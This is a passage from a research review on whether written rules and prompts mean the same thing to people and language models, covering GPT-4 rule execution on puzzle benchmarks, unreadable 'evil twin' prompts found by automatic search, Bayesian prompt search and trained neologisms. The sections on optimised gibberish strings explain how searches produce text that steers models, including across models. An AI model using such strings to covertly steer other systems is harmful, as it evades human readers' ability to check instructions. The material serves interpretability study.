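| ACRE | 59.0 | 47.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| MiniARC | 14.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 | 10.8 |

Both executors had the same rules, so the gaps between them must come from execution. When a parser applied the 100 sets of MiniSCAN rules that GPT-4 had written, 85 gave the right answer on all ten unseen commands. Testing the sets only on GPT-4 would have suggested that none were adequate. Low execution accuracy can therefore be due entirely to the executor.

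The zero makes GPT-4 look weaker than it was, because GPT-4 still got two thirds of the individual outputs right. If it had a 67.6% chance of getting each command right and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right in only about 2% of tasks ($0.676^{10} \approx 0.02$). On List Functions, where each task has eight unseen inputs, the same calculation gives 3.5%, but GPT-4 fully solved half of the tasks. Its errors there were concentrated in particular tasks, probably because it could apply some rules reliably while others were wrong or too hard for it.

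The comparison is clearest for MiniSCAN and ACRE, where GPT-4 wrote its rules in a fixed format that a program could apply directly. For lists and grids, it wrote the rules in ordinary English, then translated them into Python for a computer to run. Qiu and colleagues examined the programs and found that they often matched the rules. So on those tasks, GPT-4 could often understand a rule well enough to program it but not apply it reliably itself. The translation step also weakens the design, because a translator can fill a gap in a rule's wording without anyone noticing.

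The gap between GPT-4 and the symbolic interpreter remained when GPT-4 tested and revised the rules using its own executions. The original procedure may have favoured the interpreter, since its results decided which rules survived. With its own executions, GPT-4 fully solved 52.0% of List Functions tasks and 9.2% of MiniARC, slightly more than in the table, but only 32.0% of ACRE and still none of MiniSCAN. Asking it to reason step by step while applying the rules didn't close the gap either, and on ACRE this reduced the tasks fully solved from 47.0% to 25.0%.

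On MiniARC, most of the rules failed even with the symbolic interpreter, so a better executor could not have rescued them.

### A falling block

One of the MiniARC tasks resembles Tetris. A yellow piece falls, and any row it completes disappears. One person wrote "Drop the object" and added that full rows should disappear and whatever remains should drop. Another wrote "Slide yellow down" and mentioned that the remaining blocks turn blue.

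GPT-4's rule went cell by cell, with numbers for colours (0 for black, 1 for blue, 4 for yellow). Every 4 becomes 0. A 1 stays 1 if the cells to its left and right are both 0, or if it is in the last row. Everything else becomes 0. An invented grid makes the difference visible:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}
0&0&4&0&0\\
0&0&4&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0\\
1&1&0&1&1
\end{bmatrix}
$$

A person who drops the yellow piece will see its lower half fill the gap. The bottom row is complete, so it disappears. The upper half then falls into the bottom row and turns blue, which leaves 0 0 1 0 0. GPT-4's rule erases the yellow piece and leaves the bottom row as 1 1 0 1 1. Under this rule, a cell can be blue only if it was already blue, so nothing can fall.

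The rule is precise, but any executor that follows it will get this grid wrong. The human versions are better but incomplete. Neither specifies how far the piece should fall, because everyone knows that falling things stop when they land. The first version also omits the change of colour, which is an arbitrary convention of this puzzle that people can't infer from shared knowledge. A builder who had only that version would probably leave the last cell yellow and fail the exact-match test, just as a program would.

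People solve these puzzles mainly by looking at them, and *EasyARC* (2025) notes that visually obvious patterns can seem convoluted in a long verbal description of the grid. A person can follow "Drop the object" because they see the object as one thing. A model that gets the grid as rows of digits must first work out which digits make up the object.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 write more like a person by telling it which colours the numbers stood for and hinting that puzzles might involve rotation, reflection or Tetris. Some of its rules became easier to read, with phrases such as "mirror" and "L-shape". Accuracy with the symbolic interpreter hardly changed, and the rules fully solved 14.6% of tasks with or without the hints. The researchers suggest that readable wording may need extra effort to make it precise. Readability is evidently separate from success with a program,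 but this experiment did not test whether the new wording helped people carry out the rules.

### Ratings of clarity

Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate GPT-4's rules, but not to carry them out. They sampled 50 tasks each from List Functions and MiniARC and had crowd workers write rules for them. Other workers then compared a machine-written rule with a human-written one for the same task, judging which was clearer and which fitted the examples better. They could also answer that the two were equally good or equally bad.

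For lists, workers found the two kinds of rule about equally clear, though GPT-4's were sometimes a worse fit to the examples. For grids, they strongly preferred the human rules on both counts. How far to trust these ratings depends on whether the workers agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures this as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.53 for fit to the examples and 0.13 for clarity.

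Kappa can look worse than raw agreement when one answer is very common, because two raters will then often agree by chance. On List Functions, workers rated GPT-4's rule at least as clear as the human one 74.9% of the time, and the human rule at least as clear as GPT-4's 78.9% of the time. Given the overlap, at least 53.8% of the answers must have been "equally good". If no one answered "equally bad" and kappa was 0.13 for this dataset, two workers would have agreed on about 48% of pairs, against 40% by chance. Even judged by raw agreement, one worker's clarity rating is a weak predictor of another's.

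Low agreement between workers doesn't show that the rules were unclear, since one worker may call a rule clear because it is short and another because it covers every case. Averaging over many workers would reduce the noise, but the average would still be an opinion about the text. Acquaviva's describers had solved the puzzle from their own descriptions, which gave them stronger grounds than any rater for thinking the descriptions clear, but builders still failed about half the time.

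Ratings of fit are more useful because a reader can check them against the examples. Experts can agree on fit fairly well. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), four annotators independently classified 192 rules for grid puzzles as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. They agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70. These annotators could consult the puzzle designers' own rules, which a crowd worker usually cannot.

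Checking a rule against the given examples doesn't test it on new inputs. For one list task, GPT-4's rule was in effect to remove the last occurrence of each number, and a person's was to keep only numbers that had appeared earlier in the list. Both rules give the right output for the four examples that Qiu and colleagues print, but for the list [5, 3, 3, 5], the first gives [5, 3] and the second gives [3, 5]. A rater who compares the rules with those four examples has no reason to prefer either, while an execution test that includes such a list would distinguish them. Qiu and colleagues considered asking workers how well each rule would generalise, but dropped the question because workers in a pilot struggled to distinguish it from how well the rule fit the examples.

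### Reasoning models and written rules

GPT-4 answered most of these tasks without writing out its reasoning. Newer reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, should be better executors. Several 2025 studies tested both kinds of model with complete rules, so the models didn't have to infer anything from examples.

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on finite-state machines, which consist of a set of states and a rule for which state follows each action. The models had the whole machine in their prompt and had to track its state through a series of actions. They could mimic the procedure over short runs but lost track over long ones. Having many actions available in each state caused more errors than having many states. Bigger models were more accurate at single steps but still unreliable over many steps unless prompted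 to write down the intermediate ones.

The task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is closer to the list tasks. A model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn it receives some of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Models were much more accurate at looking up or adding alone than at doing both over a long run. *LongReasonArena* (2025) had fourteen models execute algorithms and found that they often failed at basic operations, such as checking whether a number was present, in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models had to run programs according to formal rules in the prompt. Most failed entirely on long executions, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception.

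Errors that accumulate over many steps explain much of this. An executor that gets each step right with independent probability $p$ and never corrects an error completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$. If each grid cell takes one step, 99% accuracy per step gives a 78% chance of getting a five-by-five grid entirely right. ARC grids can have up to 900 cells, and at that size even 99.9% accuracy per step gives only a 41% chance. Models newer than those in the 2025 studies probably have a higher $p$, so they can finish longer procedures. A symbolic interpreter has a $p$ of 1, so the number of steps doesn't affect its accuracy.

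Recent results on grids are harder to interpret because the models had to infer the rules themselves. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may have found the right rule and applied it inconsistently, or found a partial rule that happened to work on some grids. To tell which, researchers would need to give the model written rules.

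Beger and colleagues came closer to separating knowing a rule from applying it by asking o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both a rule and an output grid on 480 puzzles. When the puzzles came as images and the models could run Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often failed to apply rules they had worked out. Part of the problem was visual, since they struggled to recognise even the size of the grid. When o3 got the grids as text, it produced the right output for about 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who worked from images.

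Learning a rule from examples is also a different skill from following a written one, so people and models can learn rules similarly but still differ in how they follow written ones. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had language models learn from labelled examples which objects count as "wudsy", a made-up word with a hidden definition. The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computational models did, but neither people nor models had to apply a written definition.

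### Rules that suit a program

The rules in Beger's study also show why some descriptions would be hard for people to follow. In one puzzle, the solver must delete the highest and lowest shapes. A person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only". Gemini wrote a procedure that sorts the shapes by number of cells, breaks ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removes the first two. A program can do this instantly, but a person would have to count the cells of every shape and would not know from looking at the coloured squares which number stands for which colour. In general, people's rules more often contained words such as "shape" and "line", while the models' rules more often contained words such as "cell", "row" and "index".

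Part of that difference may come from the format of the puzzles. The models whose rules went into the word counts had seen grids of digits, while the people had seen pictures. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts with digits. A matched test should therefore show people and models the input in the same form, or at least give people a key to any codes in the description.

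A long, exact procedure that a person abandons or gets wrong may still be a correct description of the task. If a program applies it successfully, the fault lies in its length or format, and rewriting it could make it usable. A symbolic interpreter is therefore a useful third executor, but only for rules that someone can formalise. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles on grids, runs inferred rules as code because rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous or inconsistent, but it acknowledges that the rules of some of its puzzles are hard to express in code. For those puzzles, a failed program is weak evidence against the description, and the test has to rely on people or models.

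## Why do models obey prompts that no person can read?

Some strings that work well on a language model are not sentences in any language, unlike Gemini's rule for deleting shapes, which would be tedious for a person to apply but was still English. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had a small model complete statements about which continent a place is on. The model was right more often when the place's name was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than by "belongs to the continent of". Such a string is a pseudoprompt, meaning that it reliably makes a model give the wanted output but people can't understand it as language.

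Pseudoprompts come from automatic searches. Researchers can explain fairly well why these searches return gibberish, but much less well why models respond to it. They are also unsure how unreadable the strings are, because hardly anyone has tested them on people.

### Searching token by token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To find a prompt for a task, a search program needs example inputs with their correct outputs and a starting string of tokens. The program uses the model's calculations to estimate which single-token changes would make the correct outputs more probable. It tries a batch of these changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the string is grammatical or makes sense.

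Kervadec and colleagues used a search of this kind, AutoPrompt, on two models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each task was a factual relation, such as which continent a place is in, with up to 1,000 examples for the search. They set the machine-made strings to five tokens, the average length of the human-written phrases. Over 24 relations, the larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with the machine-made strings and 28.8% with the human phrases. It reached 58.0% with prompts made of five lists of numbers that correspond to no tokens, which nobody could read even in principle.

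This comparison favours the search, because it had adjusted its strings to the model and the examples and nobody had done the same for the human phrases. Some of the gain may come from hints about which answers are likely, since the continent string includes the name of a continent. But the strings also depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers ran the same search on untrained copies of the larger model, the strings it found scored 0% in nearly all cases.

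The model also processed the two kinds of prompt differently. The researchers recorded which of its internal units each prompt activated and scored the overlap between prompts from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind scored 33 to 66, while prompts of different kinds scored only 13 to 26. The units typical of human prompts tended to respond to ordinary words, such as "what" and "noticed" in the smaller model. Many of the units typical of machine-made prompts responded to fragments of computer code, such as "iterator" and "filename".

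Kervadec and colleagues suggest that training accidentally produced a separate pathway for unnatural text, but they don't know how units that respond to code help a model name a continent. The overlap between the two kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model, so the separation may shrink with size. Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither was trained to follow instructions.

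### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from a readable prompt and searched for an unreadable one with the same effect. They had a model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to the original prompt $p^*$. They then searched for the string $p$ that made those 100 answers most probable. To measure how closely the two prompts matched, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

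$$d(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\,d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*) - \log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

Here $d$ is an answer the model writes to the original prompt, and the formula averages how much less probable that answer is after the new string. The result is zero only if the two prompts give every possible answer the same probability. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt.

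| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence | Optimised string | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 3.7 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable after the garbled string. For GPT-4's guess, the factor is about 270 million. These factors apply to whole answers of many tokens, so small differences in wording add up.

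The garbled soil prompt is closer to the original than GPT-4's guess is, partly because the guess leaves out the request for exactly two ways. The string still contains "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". A person who reads only English can make out "aerate soil" and "ways", which is most of the request.

Over 100 prompts, when the search started from GPT-4's guess, the optimised string was closer to the original than that guess in 92% of cases. This is not very surprising, because the search only had to improve on its starting point. When it started from arbitrary tokens, the figure fell to 54%, so gibberish found from scratch was about as good as a readable guess.

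The strings also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings found on Vicuna-7B to several models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna-7B got it for 71, so 29 strings fell short of it even on the model they came from. A string that works on several models can't depend entirely on the quirks of one. But the searches that produced these strings all began with GPT-4's readable guess, and leftover English words may account for much of the transfer.

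A later study shows that leftover words are only part of the explanation. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) garbled short passages and left the questions about them in ordinary English. They shuffled the words of each passage and inserted exclamation marks, then searched for changes that made two 7B models more likely to reconstruct the original. The search evidently added something that GPT-4o could use, although GPT-4o was not used in the search. On passages about invented things, GPT-4o answered 98% of questions correctly from the original text, 61% from the shuffled words and 88% from the final string.

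Duan and colleagues describe the strings as incomprehensible to people but don't report testing them on people. In one example, the original passage states that the stock price of GoldMine Inc. rose by 20% last week. The garbled version still contains "stock", "GoldMine", "last" and "20%". Many people would probably answer correctly if asked how much the price had changed.

### What people can make out

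Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such strings token by token. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continued passages from Wikipedia, then found 208 ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. With its unneeded tokens removed, one of these reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", which the model continues with "to sell it to pay off her debts". A person might well continue it in a similar way, though not in the same words.

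In 73.2% of the strings, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Those strings had an average of 2.6 unnecessary tokens out of ten, most likely because the search had to fill a fixed number of places. Across all the strings, about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. The last token was almost always necessary, and it usually led naturally into the continuation, as "decides" leads into "to sell".

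The researchers also tested 10,000 common tokens as substitutes for each remaining token. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was about 303 because some had hundreds or thousands of unrelated substitutes. Tokens with few substitutes usually carried meaning, and their substitutes were often related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

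The researchers also tested whether people could tell which tokens mattered. The four of them did the labelling themselves, covering 1,971 tokens between them in random order. For each token, they saw the complete string and the continuation it had produced, then marked the token as important or not. On a sample of about 50 tokens, all four agreed on 63.3% and at least three agreed on 89.8%. Random labelling with equal odds would have given 12.5% and 62.5%, so they agreed more often than chance would predict, although chance alone could produce much of the 89.8%.

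The labels also matched the model's behaviour. Tokens the researchers had labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes. The median for unimportant tokens is given as 15 in the paper's main text and 35 in an appendix. The appendix figure is more likely to be right, because 15 is the median for all tokens, and the unimportant ones should be above it. Important tokens had fewer substitutes both among language-like tokens (2 against 23) and among digits, punctuation and code fragments (13.5 against 83), so the labellers were doing more than picking out real words.

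This is good evidence that experts can partly read the strings when they can see the result, but much weaker evidence that people could follow them. Nobody in this test had to predict how a string would continue, which is harder than explaining an output after seeing it. The labellers also knew the project well. If they already suspected that final tokens mattered most, they could have marked those as important without making sense of the rest.

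Rakotonirina and colleagues then deleted tokens from the original Wikipedia passages and found that, on average, 61% could be removed without changing the continuation. Here too, the last token was the hardest to remove. The model therefore relies on a few words and on the end of the text for ordinary prose as well as for gibberish. This makes a completely separate mechanism for pseudoprompts less plausible, though the model may still use different internal units for them. The later study, which shares Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni with the earlier one, gives a more ordinary explanation of how the strings work.

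In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found support for both views. They made evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model they had trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. They then removed one token at a time and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted. A single token usually had far more influence than the others, and it was often a punctuation mark. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the twin was a list of words that included "Bee", "Bananas" and "Tom" and ended with a full stop. Removing the full stop shifted the model's behaviour by 16.23, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, shifted it by 2.75. The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence, at 14.80.

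Simple classifiers, however, could tell the twins from ordinary prompts using only a small part of a model's internal activity. In the instruction-tuned models, the internal states for a prompt and its twin began similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The twins also used tokens that were rarer in the training data. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models may have learned these tokens poorly, which could make these tokens produce stronger signals during the search. This conjecture would help explain the odd vocabulary.

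The 2023 twin study seems to contradict the finding that many tokens hardly matter. Replacing a token with a placeholder for unknown text generally disturbed the twins more than it did the original prompts. But the placeholder may itself be disruptive, while trying 10,000 ordinary tokens gives many chances to find a harmless substitute. The studies also measured different things. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most likely continuation changed, and a token can affect the probabilities of many possible answers without changing which continuation is most likely.

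### The missing term

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to the quantity that a search minimises. For a target answer $a$, the usual search looks for the question $q$ with the lowest value of

$$-\log P(a\mid q)$$

The search looks for a string that makes the answer as probable as possible. This problem has been called ill-posed. A best string always exists, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length, but many strings can score almost equally well, and the formula doesn't favor readable ones. The models in the continent experiment had 50,265 tokens in their vocabulary, which allows about $3\times10^{23}$ strings of five tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these are English phrases, so a search that ignores readability will probably end at a string that is not English.

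Bayes' theorem supplies the missing preference. The probability that a question $q$ lies behind the answer $a$ is

$$P(q\mid a) = \frac{P(a\mid q)\,P(q)}{P(a)}$$

The prior, $P(q)$, is how probable the question is as a piece of text before anyone considers the answer. $P(a)$ is the same for every question and can be left out. Taking the negative logarithm of the rest gives a new quantity to minimise:

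$$-\log P(a\mid q) - \log P(q)$$

A language model can estimate both terms. The added term is large for gibberish and smaller for fluent text, as three invented candidates show.

| Candidate | $P(a\mid q)$ | $P(q)$ | First term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled string | 0.9 | $10^{-40}$ | 0.1 | 92.2 |
| The right question | 0.5 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.7 | 28.3 |
| A commonplace question about something else | 0.01 | $10^{-9}$ | 4.6 | 25.3 |

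The garbled string has the lowest value on the first term alone. With both terms, it does much worse than the right question, but the commonplace question has the lowest value of all, even though it gives the target answer only 1% of the time. The prior removes gibberish by favouring probable text, which may not be about the right subject.

The formula also helps explain an earlier disappointing result. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text to their 2023 search, the strings became more fluent but matched the original prompts less well. Some loss is expected, since an extra requirement can't improve the best possible score on the original one.

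The Bayesian account explains why a search passes over readable prompts, but it takes the model's probabilities as given, so it does not explain why a garbled string makes the right answer probable. The best evidence on that question is still the work on final tokens and leftover keywords, and the failure of the search on untrained models.

### Fluency, confidence and the missing readers

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested their account on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, which they had first trained further on general-knowledge questions similar to those in the test. The test used 371 questions and their answers. Each method had to find a question for a given answer. The researchers then compared the model's confidence in the answer given that question, $P(a\mid q)$, and the question's fluency, $P(q)$, with the same measures for the real question.

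A greedy search that ignored the prior produced strings with higher confidence than the real questions but very low fluency. When the search included the prior and began from a random start, its confidence was close to that of the real questions, but the strings were still gibberish. For example, when the real question asked who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles and the answer was Roger Federer, it returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". A search that changes one token at a time can easily get stuck among bad strings, even when the formula would rank a good question much higher.

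Their own method therefore starts from a readable question, written by a second copy of the model that they trained to produce questions from answers. The program then repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete tokens. It accepts or rejects each proposal at random, with odds that depend on how the change affects the combined probability of question and answer. Over many steps, this produces a sample of plausible questions instead of a single best one. The results were the most fluent of any method, and confidence was slightly lower than for the real questions. For the Wimbledon answer, the method produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page".

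Much of the improvement came from the starting point. When the greedy search with the prior also began from a question written by the backwards model, it came close to the new method on both measures. A good starting point may also have helped *BayesPO* (2026), another Bayesian search, which began with the best prompts an earlier optimiser had found for the 24 instruction-induction tasks. Its prompt for changing active sentences to passive scored 1.00 with a model. The instruction is clear, but it is followed by an irrelevant remark about a response, and the prompt stops mid-sentence. A person could probably follow it, but the paper reports no human score for it.

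*BayesPrompt* has "human readable prompts" in its title but reports no judgements by people. It measures fluency as the probability that a language model gives the text. The new method explicitly favours text with a high $P(q)$, so its good fluency score is partly built in. The method can also shorten a question, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities because fewer factors below 1 are multiplied.

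The researchers also asked a language model to judge the four candidate questions for each answer as a "careful human reviewer" would, choosing the one most likely to elicit the target answer and giving some weight to natural wording. The new method won 329 of the 371 comparisons. The judge rated its grammar mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, while scores for the other methods peaked between 0.4 and 0.5. These comparisons were easy to win because the other methods had all started from random tokens. A person is hardly needed to tell a sentence from "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", but is needed to decide whether people would understand the sentence as intended.

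In one of the method's own examples, the real question was when Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, but the method produced "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?" Most people can read that sentence, but it asks about something else. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Prompts* that fluent but deliberately irrelevant prompts can steer a model without describing the task at all.

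### A perfect score from a model and none from people

Suppose a model gets every answer right with some string, and people get every answer wrong with the same string. If the model does badly without the string, then the string is an effective prompt for that model on those inputs. If the same people can do the task with an ordinary, correct instruction, then the string failed to describe the task to them.

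The string then works like a library call number, which leads someone who knows the system to the right book without describing its contents. Other models that respond to the string share the necessary associations, but a person still can't learn the task from reading it. The string also can't be wrong in the way that "Reverse the input" is wrong as a description of giving a word's opposite, because it makes no claim that a person could check against the examples. The only way to find out what it does on a new kind of input is to run the model.

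A score of zero may also apply only to the group of readers tested. Hungarian speakers would understand more of the soil string than other people, and people who know programming might recognise fragments that look like noise to others. Testing the string on several kinds of reader would show whether it is unintelligible or just unfamiliar to some readers.

None of these studies asked people to act on a string without first seeing the output, so the human score of zero is an assumption. For the soil string, that assumption is probably false. The continent string would be a harder test if the places were well chosen. A person who just copied "Antarctica" from it would be right about Lavoisier Island, which is in the dataset, but wrong about Kenya.

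## Can a readable description score well with a model and still be wrong?

A readable description can score well with a model and still be wrong. The model may already know the task and need no description, or the words may mean something to the model that they don't mean to people. A search may also have picked the description because it happened to suit that model, or the scoring rule may be too lenient to penalize the mistake. A fluent description is more likely to mislead than a garbled string, because a researcher who can read it and sees that a model scores well with it will probably assume that it is correct.

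### Tasks the executor already knows

For the plural task in the 2023 benchmark, 24% of InstructGPT's instructions read "Add 's' to the end of each word". A person who followed this literally would write "boxs" for "box" and "lifes" for "life". When InstructGPT executed the instruction, it often produced the correct plural anyway, including "lives". Honovich and colleagues report that InstructGPT's instructions for this task scored about as well as human-written ones, but they give only an average over all 100 instructions, not a separate score for this wording.

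Most English nouns form the plural by adding "s", so a person who followed the description literally would also do well. If 85 of 100 test words were regular, the executor's own knowledge would account for at most 15 points of its score.

InstructGPT usually described the task of giving a word's opposite as "Reverse the input", but it followed that instruction literally. For "won", this gives "now" instead of "lost", so the loose description scored worse than it might have. The plural instruction may have worked better because adding an "s" to a noun strongly suggests plurals, while reversing a string of letters is a familiar task in its own right.

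GPT-3 often wrote instructions that didn't describe the task. Its instructions scored below 10% on 20 of the 24 tasks, but they came close to the human-written ones on three: putting sentences into the passive, making them more formal, and choosing which of two events caused the other. For the passive, 24% of GPT-3's instructions were "The friend wrote the following output:". This phrase has nothing to do with the passive, and it was also GPT-3's most common instruction for rating the similarity of two sentences. Yet it apparently led InstructGPT to put many of the sentences into the passive. On this task, GPT-3's instructions even outscored InstructGPT's own, nearly all of which told the reader to swap subject and object. Execution accuracy therefore ranked irrelevant instructions above ones that described half of the task.

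Honovich and colleagues attribute the other two results largely to lenient scoring. The formality task gives credit for every word that the output shares with the expected answer. If the output has $a$ words, the expected answer has $b$, and they share $m$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

An executor that copies "I can't stand his temper" shares three words with the expected "I cannot tolerate his temper" and scores 0.60. Copying would score 0.30 on average over the four formality examples printed in the paper. InstructGPT scored only 0.56 on this task with five worked examples in its prompt, so copying the input scores about half as high as a capable model.

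In the cause task, the executor sees two sentences and must repeat the one that describes the cause. The test set contains every pair in both orders, so an executor that always repeats the first sentence is right exactly half the time. An empty instruction can therefore score quite well whether or not the executor understands the task.

### A word with a private meaning

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a way to make a model describe something it had learned without seeing a definition. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers adjusted only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged.

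Each training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a ... answer", with the new word in the gap. Training made answers with a chosen property, such as being one sentence long, more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely. The researchers trained words for seven properties, each with 700 questions and three answers per question, and tested them on 100 other questions. The word trained for single-sentence answers cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 1.9.

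They then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of that word. Gemma's reply gave a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed synonyms including "absence", "void" and "lack". But when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They also tried the phrase on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model whose vocabulary they had not changed, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

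Hewitt and colleagues call this kind of test plug-in evaluation. It replaces the new word in a prompt with the model's description of that word and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. It is a form of execution accuracy in which the target is the effect of the trained word.

The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an ordinary word that causes a behaviour in models that people would not connect with it. They tested the word only on models, so the claim about people is their own judgement. Most people would find "a lack answer" an odd request, but some might guess that it means an answer with something left out, and write less. "Identical" may be a better example. Gemma gave it as one of the synonyms for a word trained to produce short answers, and asking for "an identical answer" cut the average length from 787 words to 381. It is hard to see why a person would respond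 that way.

Asking for any particular kind of answer might make a model more concise, which could explain part of the effect. Other synonyms for the single-sentence word provide a rough control. "Give me a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, so an unexpected noun alone is not enough to shorten the answers. "Text" reduced the average to 17.7, nearly as much as "lack" did, and "statement" reduced it to 7.0, an effect a person could have predicted.

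To compare properties measured in different units, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers each word or description covered:

$$R = \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

Here $b$ is the average for ordinary answers, $t$ is the average for the training answers, and $x$ is the average with the word or description being tested. For "lack", the formula gives $(42.9-15.8)/(42.9-1.2)$, or 65%.

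They also produced longer descriptions by having Gemma answer twelve questions about each new word, such as what kind of responses the word refers to, and having Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction. The table gives $R$ in per cent. The synonyms are the best that Gemma offered in a separate, systematic test, which did not include "lack".

| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
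|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The average of 83% is slightly inflated because a description that overshoots its target counts as better than perfect. Capping every value at 100% lowers the average to 78%.

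Many of the weak synonyms seem to be left over from the start of training. The numbers for each new word began as a copy of those for an existing word, which was "accurate" for the three length properties and "single" for the rest. Gemma's synonyms for the word that made it overuse "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these had much effect, so plug-in evaluation correctly rejected a wrong description.

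It did not reject the description with the highest score in the table. The training answers for that property were factually wrong or otherwise badly flawed, but the description called for unhelpful replies, often a random word or string of characters. A language model rated how well answers fitted the property on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave the resulting answers an average of 9.3, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. Replying "banana" to a question about promotion at work is incorrect, but anyone who read this description would expect obvious nonsense from the model and would be unprepared for a plausible falsehood, which is far more dangerous.

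A human executor would not have exposed this mistake. People who followed the description would also write random words, and the same rating scale would presumably reward them for it. Finding the mistake requires comparing the actual answers with those from the trained word.

The refusal description has a different flaw. It applies only if the user's input contains "the 'neologism' placeholder", a leftover from the questionnaire. Ordinary questions don't contain this placeholder, so read literally, the description doesn't require any unusual response to them. Gemma still covered 76% of the distance with it, so it evidently did not apply the condition literally.

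Gemini may also have contributed to the long descriptions. The questionnaire answers contained both the trained behaviour and Gemma's remarks about it, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini drew on how often the word "like" appeared in them. If so, what looks like Gemma's description of itself is partly Gemini's description of a sample of Gemma's output.

### Choosing the best of many

Hewitt and colleagues used the models' descriptions without selecting among them, but prompt optimisers generate many and keep the one that scores best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* describes a method that generates 50 candidate instructions by default and tests them on training examples. In its main experiment, InstructGPT generated the candidates and also executed them, both for the ranking and for the final test. The winners averaged 0.810 over the middle range of results,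 compared with 0.749 for human-written instructions that Honovich's team had checked for correctness. The winners were selected for their effect on InstructGPT.

An instruction can win such a contest for several reasons, which a simple model separates:

$$A_E(I) = g(I) + h_E(I) + \varepsilon$$

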